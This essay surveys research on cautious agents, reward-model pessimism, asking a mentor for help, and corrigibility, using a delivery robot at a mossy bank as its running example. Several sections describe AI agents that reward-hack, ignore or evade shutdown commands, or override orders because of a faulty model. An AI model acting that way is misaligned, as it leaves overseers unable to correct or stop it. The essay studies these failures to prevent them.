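Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately poor scoring rules, one of which rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. In all three, quantilizers did better on the true objective than agents that optimised the poor score. A quantilizer that copied the top 1% of human runs also clearly beat plain imitation in the hopping game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only game of the three where the theoretical guarantee applied.

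$D$ itself is the problem for the robot beyond the bank, because every route there has probability zero in the recordings. Somebody would have to model what drivers would do on the far side. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests that the natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a suitably conditioned generative model, but such a model will assign a probability to crossing moss whether or not there is any basis for it.

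### Penalties for leaving a reference policy

Developers of language models usually keep them near human behaviour with a penalty. The model earns its reward minus $\beta$ times its KL divergence from a reference policy $\pi_0$, which is typically a model trained to imitate human text. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) gives the policy that does best under this objective:

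$$\pi^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

An action the reference policy never takes stays at probability zero, but a rare one can become common if its reward is high enough. Suppose $\beta=1$, the reference policy takes an action once in 1,000 times, and the reward model overrates that action by 10 points relative to everything else. The action's odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the optimised policy takes it 96% of the time.

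The reference policy therefore has to be very good at ruling actions out. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an imitator is bad at this in exactly the situations where it matters. A careful imitator that has never seen drivers near moss can't be sure that they wouldn't race across it, so it has to give that some probability, which optimisation can then exploit.

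Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Suppose a driver would never cross moss, but the imitator assigns crossing a 1% probability and the agent crosses 1% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the driver is infinite. Training the imitator keeps the driver's divergence from the imitator small, and the penalty keeps the agent's divergence from the imitator small, but even together they don't limit the agent's divergence from the driver.

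Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable account of the demonstrator and gives shorter programs more weight. For any program that describes the drivers well, there is a second program that behaves identically until something unprecedented happens, such as the first contact with moss, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Both fit the recordings equally well. The second is longer only by the instructions for recognising moss and pursuing the reward. If these take 10 extra bits, the imitator gives the second program about a thousandth of the weight of the first, and an agent can behave like the second program for a one-off penalty of about 10 bits, or 7 nats (the same quantity in natural logarithms). It can then pursue the reward indefinitely without further penalty.

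More recordings change this only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before. Cohen and colleagues prove that these events run out more slowly than any computable rate. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with a language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher talking to a student, and its reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. Mixtral supplied the student's words and was also the reference policy, and the agent had a total divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for each conversation. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and once both sides had gone quiet, staying silent used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 10 nats, an agent can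 always do something that the reference policy does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." When another model compared transcripts, it chose the original model's over those of the agent with the larger budget 89% of the time.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it maximises reward, so the experiment doesn't test the claim that maximising reward makes behaviour simple. Mixtral also isn't an ideal Bayesian, and a network might extend careful driving to moss more sensibly than the theorem allows. Still, the argument is a good reason not to assume that a better imitator is a safer anchor.

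Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator instead. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. Suppose three models put the driver's chance of crossing at 90%, 50% and 0%, and the chance of going round at 10%, 50% and 100%. The pessimistic imitator gives crossing 0% and going round 10%, and it asks for help with the remaining 90% probability. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the real driver would. An agent's divergence from the driver is then no greater than its divergence from the imitator.

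Nobody knows how to compute this imitator at a useful scale. A few trained networks could stand in for the set of models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the important possibilities.

### Scoring below the estimate

Pessimism can also go into the reward model. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* considers rewards that are weighted sums of known features, and has the agent choose the policy that does best under the worst weights still compatible with the comparisons. For a single option with features $\phi$, the pessimistic score takes roughly this form:

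$$\hat\theta^{\top}\phi\;-\;c\,\sqrt{\phi^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\phi}$$

Here $\hat\theta$ contains the fitted weights, $\Sigma$ measures how much evidence the comparisons provide in each direction, and $c$ sets the degree of caution. In the simplest case, people compare each surface with dirt and every surface has its own weight. A surface that appears in $n$ comparisons then loses $c/\sqrt n$ points. With $c=2$, the penalty is 0.2 points after 100 comparisons and 1 point after four.

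The paper proves that the loss from acting on pessimistic scores shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, including in the earlier case where acting on the ordinary fitted reward keeps the expected loss above 0.1 forever. The theorem requires the comparisons to cover the behaviour the agent is trying to match. Without comparisons about moss, only the theory's cap on the size of the weights limits the subtraction. If whoever set the cap chose one that allows a penalty of 40, the robot applies a penalty of 40 to moss.

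Pessimism is one way to correct estimates that are high by accident. In the earlier example with 200 routes, subtracting twice its typical error from each estimate would leave the best-looking familiar route at 2.0 and the best-looking unfamiliar one at 1.6, so the robot would prefer the familiar route. Shrinking each estimate to its expected true value leads to the same choice without any aversion to risk. The case for being more cautious than that is strongest when nobody knows how large the errors are, or when a mistake would do far more harm than a missed opportunity.

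Large networks have no explicit list of features, so researchers have to approximate. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) subtracts a similar penalty, calculated from the reward model's internal representation of an answer. The penalty is large when that representation is unusual compared with those of answers the language model produced before reinforcement learning.

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, look for the errors by letting an optimiser find them. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model and trains it further to minimise

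$$\left(V_r(\pi_r)-V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)+\beta\,\mathcal{L}(r)$$

$\pi_r$ is best-of-$n$ sampling with the reward model $r$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy. The first term lowers the scores of answers that $r$ currently favours. The second term, the error on the human comparisons, stops the model from lowering the scores of answers that people preferred, so scores stay high only where the comparisons support them.

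On a standard task of summarising online posts, using the pessimistic model to choose answers raised the win rate against human-written summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then trained a policy against it with no KL penalty. The policy moved far from the data but still wrote summaries that were generally as good as or better than those of other current methods. They conclude that a KL penalty can be too weak for some policies and too strict for others, because distance from the data is not the same as error.

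The summaries were an easy test in one respect, because every answer resembled ones people had already compared. On moss, the comparisons would do nothing to keep the score up, so the training would lower it whether or not anybody minds.

### Which bad cases count

In all these methods, someone decides which possibilities the agent plans for. Even a technical setting, such as the number of random draws used to represent the agent's beliefs, can change what it does. If the agent at the fork uses ten draws, there is a 35% chance that none of them contains the −50, and it will then walk in even though it plans for the worst case among its draws. With 100 draws, it will almost certainly stay out.

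Adding more hypotheses doesn't make the agent safer indefinitely, because eventually every option will look terrible under at least one of them. Suppose the robot is carrying medicine. If it considers only what crossing might do to the moss, it goes round. If it also considers that a patient might die during the detour, the worst case for going round may be worse than the worst case for crossing, in which case it crosses. A planner that lists the dangers of acting but not those of waiting is biased towards waiting, which may or may not be what people want.

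One way to keep a far-fetched disaster from determining every choice is to drop hypotheses whose probability is below some threshold, as Cohen and colleagues do in choosing their set of plausible models. Another is to average over the worst share of cases instead of using only the very worst. Both methods depend on the prior being roughly right about moss, where the recordings can't correct it.

Caution also helps only if the agent notices that it has met something new. A robot whose classifier labels moss as grass will apply a penalty of 3 with complete confidence, like the robots in the last version of Lavaland. Working from raw sensor readings did much better there, but with enough readings every patch of ground is new in some way, and a robot that treated every wet leaf as unfamiliar would never deliver anything. The robot therefore has to know which differences might matter to people,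 which is part of what it was trying to learn.

### Never finding out

An agent that always avoids the third branch never learns its true value. If it will face the same fork 100 times and a single visit would reveal that value, always choosing the safe option earns 200. Going in once, and returning only if the branch turns out to be good, earns 915 on average. Always playing safe would be the better policy only if the single bad visit lost more than about 7,200, instead of 50. Caution therefore makes most sense where a mistake is both very large and impossible to undo, and an agent that can tell such mistakes from ordinary ones could take more risks everywhere else.

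People may accept the lost opportunities anyway. Cohen and colleagues say their approach aims at "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance", not at the best a machine could do. That trade-off seems reasonable for a delivery robot, but it is harder to accept for a system that might find a cure for a disease by a route no researcher would have taken, since a reference policy modeled on researchers would give that route very little probability.

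The robot could compromise by driving onto the first metre of moss, at a loss of at most 40, and checking for damage. It would learn how deep the wheels sink and, if it came back a month later, whether the moss had recovered. One visit to the branch at the fork reveals its value, but the value of crossing the moss depends on what the drivers think of the wheel tracks. The robot could cross a hundred times without learning that unless one of them told it.

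## Asking and deferring to a person

The robot can also stop at the edge of the moss and call one of the drivers, so it no longer has to choose between taking the risk and never finding out. But it needs a rule for when to call, and it has to decide how much to trust the answer, since the driver has never been on the moss either.

### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, combine worst-case planning with a mentor, which is a person or a trusted policy that can choose an action for the agent. Their idealised agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and doesn't know how its environment works. It starts with a set of world-models and gives each one a prior probability. Each model predicts the next observation and reward from everything that has happened so far.

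At every step, the agent updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It keeps the most probable models, going down the list until their total probability passes a threshold $\beta$ (which has nothing to do with the rationality parameter). It then looks for the policy that does best under whichever of the kept models is worst for it:

$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

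$\mathcal{M}^{\beta}$ is the set of kept models, and $V_{\nu}^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$, from 0 to 1, if model $\nu$ is true. Suppose the robot has four models of what happens on moss, with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. Going round is worth 0.5 under all of them, while crossing is worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. With $\beta=0.85$, the robot keeps two models and crosses, because crossing is worth at least 0.8 under both. With $\beta=0.95$, it keeps three models and goes round, because crossing is worth only 0.1 under the third.

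The agent also keeps probabilities for different models of the mentor. To decide whether to call the mentor, it randomly draws one world-model and one mentor-model according to their probabilities, then calculates the value that mentor would achieve in that world. It calls if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount. It also calls whenever its worst-case value is zero. Suppose the more cautious robot draws the most probable world-model and a mentor who crosses. The mentor's value is 0.9 and the robot's worst-case value is 0.5. If the random amount is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the robot has a 20% chance of calling.

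Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, and that the probability that it calls the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5. In the long run, the agent takes the better action more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

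### Events without a precedent

A third guarantee covers events that have never happened before, such as the robot's first contact with moss, provided a program can recognise them within certain limits on time and memory. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never be the first to cause such an event, although the mentor might.

The proof pairs the true world-model with a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. Until then, both models fit the data equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays fixed. With a high enough $\beta$, the agent keeps the twin in its set, so any plan that would cause the event is worth nothing in the worst case. The agent therefore picks another plan or, if every plan is worth nothing, calls the mentor. A similar twin undermined the ideal imitator in the previous section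 by predicting that the drivers would do something strange once they met moss, but here the twin keeps the agent off the moss.

The agent respects the precedent with a probability of at least $1-(1-\beta)/w$, where $w$ is the twin's prior probability. If $w$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be above 0.99999999 for this bound to keep the risk below 1%. Nobody has to list the events in advance or know which ones are bad. But once the mentor has driven on to the moss, even by mistake, this precedent no longer keeps the robot off it.

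Nobody can compute this agent for a realistic set of world-models. The set must include the true environment, and the performance guarantee holds only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to get there. The agent must also observe its rewards, and the true rewards must stay above some minimum greater than zero. The guarantee about precedents doesn't depend on the rewards reflecting what people want, which is a strength on the moss. The performance guarantee is less useful there because it compares the agent with the mentor by a reward signal that nobody knows how to set.

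### Asking without seeing any reward

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that observes no rewards. Every action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, and the agent aims for a high product of these probabilities. It never sees the probabilities and can only ask a mentor, who shows what she would do in the current situation.

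Their first result is that, in the worst case, any agent whose calls to the mentor become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where the right action in one gives no information about the right action in another. The agent can ask about only a few regions and has to guess in the rest. Each wrong guess may carry little risk, but an agent that takes a 0.1% risk of catastrophe 10,000 times has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one.

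Asking works under two further assumptions. The mentor's policy has to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other assumption is *local generalisation*, which limits how much worse it can be to use the mentor's action from a different situation:

$$|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))|\;\le\; L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

Here $\mu(x,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ avoids catastrophe in situation $x$, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is a constant. The agent follows its learned policy if the mentor chose the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the task gets longer, the agent's total risk gets closer to the mentor's, and the agent asks on a smaller share of steps.

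*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to tasks where the agent must also achieve something and may be unable to undo its mistakes. It compares a run by the agent with a run by the mentor from the same start. Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee instead compares the two from wherever the agent has ended up, so an agent that did irreparable damage early on could still satisfy it. In the 2025 theorem, the agent's average loss per step relative to the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help. The agent never uses a reward, so this holds for any reward function, and the agent can do well by a reward it was never told if the mentor does well by it.

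The number of calls in $T$ steps grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps take about 32,000 calls with one dimension, 100,000 with two and 530,000 with ten. Starting the agent with a set of recordings might greatly reduce the number of calls.

The algorithm also needs a perfect measure of the distance between situations, which would amount to a flawless detector of unfamiliar situations. Nobody has one. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across. They probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure would have to place them far apart. A robot that measures only colour and softness will place moss close to grass and won't ask a person for help.

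### The off-switch game

These agents call because their designers gave them a rule for calling. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, ask when an agent that is only trying to do what is best for a person would defer to her without such a rule. Their robot can act at once, which is worth $U$ to her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also propose the action and wait, leaving her free to switch it off. The robot doesn't know $U$, but she does, and if she is rational she allows the action only when $U$ isn't negative. Waiting then beats the robot's next best option by

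$$\Delta=\min\{\,\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)],\;\mathbb{E}[\max(-U,0)]\,\}$$

The first term is the benefit the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting immediately. $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot's beliefs give some probability to both positive and negative values of $U$.

At the cautious agent's fork described earlier, the risky branch gives 10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise, while the safe branch gives a certain 2. Measured against the safe branch, $U$ is either 8 or −52, so $\Delta$ is 5.2, the smaller of $0.9\times 8=7.2$ and $0.1\times 52=5.2$. If the agent lets a walker who knows which outcome the risky branch will give decide, it gets 9.2 on average, instead of the 4 it would average by always taking the risky branch.

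People also make mistakes. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|m|\Pr(C)$$

where $\pi^H(U)$ is the probability that she lets the robot act, and $C$ is the event that she overrules its best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decision follows the true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions have little to do with the quality of its driving, so it shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

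*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any kind of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), if the person is imperfectly rational, a robot will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about her preferences. But designers can't add unlimited uncertainty, because a robot that is uncertain about everything chooses badly, and the loss grows with the number of options it has.

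### What obedience costs

A robot that always obeys can't do better than the person giving the orders. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compare this robot with one that treats each order as evidence of what the person wants, then does whatever seems best. If its model of the person is right, the second robot never does worse on average than the obedient one, and it does better if the person makes mistakes. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that are right.

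The cost is easy to calculate at the cautious agent's fork. Suppose an adviser is right with probability $p$, whether the branch is good or bad, and her advice is free. An agent that always obeys her gets

$$0.9\,[10p+2(1-p)]+0.1\,[2p-50(1-p)]=12.4p-3.2$$

This beats the 4 points from acting on expectation only if $p$ is above about 0.58.

The case for disobedience depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, when the robot's model lacked some of the features the person cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. When the model had unnecessary features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of too many features and, for now, too much obedience.

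Suppose a robot has learned a penalty of 3 per metre for driving on grass, but its model has no feature for moss. A driver orders it to take the 20-metre detour around the mossy bank. The robot calculates a penalty of 20 for the detour and 15 for crossing, so it may treat her order as a mistake and drive across. Milli and colleagues suggest that a robot obey every order for a trial period and check how many of the orders make sense under its model. If too few do, it should keep obeying. This worked in their simulations, but a trial on the near side of the bank would not reveal the missing feature, because no orders there would depend on moss.

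### When the agent thinks it has learned enough

The incentive to defer shrinks with the agent's uncertainty. Suppose the agent at the fork becomes surer that the third branch is good, while the adviser stays as reliable as before:

| Agent's probability that the branch is good | Value of acting alone | Value of obeying an adviser who is right 90% of the time | Reliability above which obeying pays |
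|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 58% |
| 99% | 9.4 | 9.1 | 94% |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 9.2 | 99.4% |

An agent whose confidence is justified is right to stop listening, as the car is right to ignore the toddler, but an agent whose confidence comes from a faulty model ignores the person who could have corrected it. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Once an agent has learned everything it thinks people's reactions can teach it, its uncertainty no longer gives it a reason to let people correct it.

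Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs small games in which a robot ignores an instruction to shut down because its reward function is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. In one game, the first option is worth 1 and the second is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. Only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it believe the second option is worth either 2 or 54, so it chooses that option whatever the person says. The person therefore gets the −50 outcome 5% of the time, an average loss of 2.5 points, which is more than the person can gain in all the other cases.

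Hard-coding the robot to obey the shutdown command raises the person's expected result to 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the one place where the command works, the faulty version avoids it, and the expected result is negative again.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether such agents should treat a shutdown command as mere evidence, which Milli and colleagues defend and Carey criticizes. One reply to Carey is to give the agent beliefs broad enough that it never rules out the truth. Carey answers that reasoning over every possible set of values is intractable, and that a shutdown button is meant for when everything else has gone wrong. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also concludes that uncertainty about the reward is not a full solution.

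Another reply is that new uncertainty keeps arising. A robot that has learned all about grass may become unsure again when it meets moss, and people's preferences change. This is a good answer if the robot's model can represent moss, but Carey's argument is about models that can't.

A third reply is to stop relying on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction in every environment where it can be switched off and can tamper with its own reward. The paper instead proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the agent considers its task only after the safety rewards have ruled out certain actions. This looks like the best of the three replies when the agent's model is wrong, because the agent would accept correction even if it were certain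 about the moss. It secures the driver's power to stop the robot but doesn't ensure that she uses that power well.

### An adviser who has never been there

Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. A hospital can meet this condition by having an experienced doctor supervise an AI surgeon, but nobody has experience with situations that no human has ever reached.

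The robot can easily overrate her. If she has been right 95% of the time in familiar situations and the robot assumes she will be as reliable at the fork, it will expect 8.6 points from obeying her. But if she is guessing, obeying is worth 3 points, less than the 4 it would get by ignoring her. People facing questions beyond their knowledge may also give the same answer to everything. The robot gets 2 points every time if she says no to anything new, and 4, the same as without her, if she always says yes.

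Calling more people helps if they make different mistakes. If three independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 78% of the time, which raises the value of obeying from 5.5 to 6.5. If all three share a mistake, such as thinking moss is a kind of grass, the second and third calls add nothing.

The form of the question matters too. In the off-switch game, the person approves or rejects the robot's plan. Cohen and Hutter instead have a mentor choose the action herself, because she may not see that a complicated plan leads to a disaster her own choices would never cause. For example, a driver who would never drive on moss might approve a list of forty steering commands that crosses it. Asking the person what she would do is therefore safer than asking her to approve a plan, although it limits the robot to what she can think of.

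All these calculations assume that there is a right answer and that she gives it with probability $p$. If she has no settled preference about moss, $p$ has no meaning. The robot may still have a reason to ask her, because the decision may be hers to make. Someone who asks a neighbour before cutting down a shared hedge is asking for permission as well as finding out what the neighbour wants. On this view, a robot that could predict her answer perfectly would still need her permission, so learning more wouldn't remove its reason to defer. But the robot would then have to know whose decision it is, and the moss is probably the park keeper's responsibility rather than the driver's.

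### Stopping or carrying on as usual

People don't always want a robot to stop while it waits for an answer. In *Imagining In-distribution States* (2024), Sheidlower, Bethel and colleagues reported an experiment with 18 people and a robot arm that had learned to carry cups of liquid without spilling. Each participant had to "water" five containers evenly with beads by tilting the robot's wrist while the arm moved the cup along the row. The arm's policy did not normally encounter tilted cups.

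The researchers compared three ways of handling this. The first left the policy unaltered. The second stopped the arm while it was spilling. In the third, called IODA, the arm acted as if it were in the most similar familiar state, so it continued along its usual path.

The unaltered policy did worst, because tilting the cup made the arm move off in an unexpected direction. IODA spilled or misplaced the fewest beads and came closest to what participants expected. Its advantage over stopping was modest, both in accuracy ($p\approx0.020$) and in matching expectations ($p\approx0.006$). The Bayes factor for accuracy was about 3, so the data were only about three times as likely if the two methods differed than if they didn't. Participants also finished sooner with IODA, and many said they needed some trial and error to work out the stopping rule.

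IODA succeeded because the participant had created the strange state on purpose and it was harmless, so the arm could safely ignore the tilt. A delivery robot that used the same method on moss would match it to the most similar familiar ground, grass, and drive across. Stopping would delay the delivery, which matters little unless the robot is carrying medicine.

### What developers tell their models

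Developers of deployed language models have to instruct them on how to handle unfamiliar, high-stakes cases. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that if the model thinks it should depart from what the people it works for want, it should choose the most cautious option available, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, rather than take drastic action by itself. It acknowledges that waiting for a person can slow long tasks, so it suggests asking questions without stopping work and keeping choices reversible. It also says that a pause is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. The late 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that models should stay within an agreed scope of autonomy and control and report side effects.

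Both documents rely on the model's judgement about when to ask, but neither makes asking depend on a calculation like the one at the fork. That is sensible, because an overconfident model would get the calculation wrong when it most needed to ask. The model still has to recognise that an action is destructive or outside its scope. It also can't ask about everything, since a person who gets hundreds of requests a day will start approving them without reading them.
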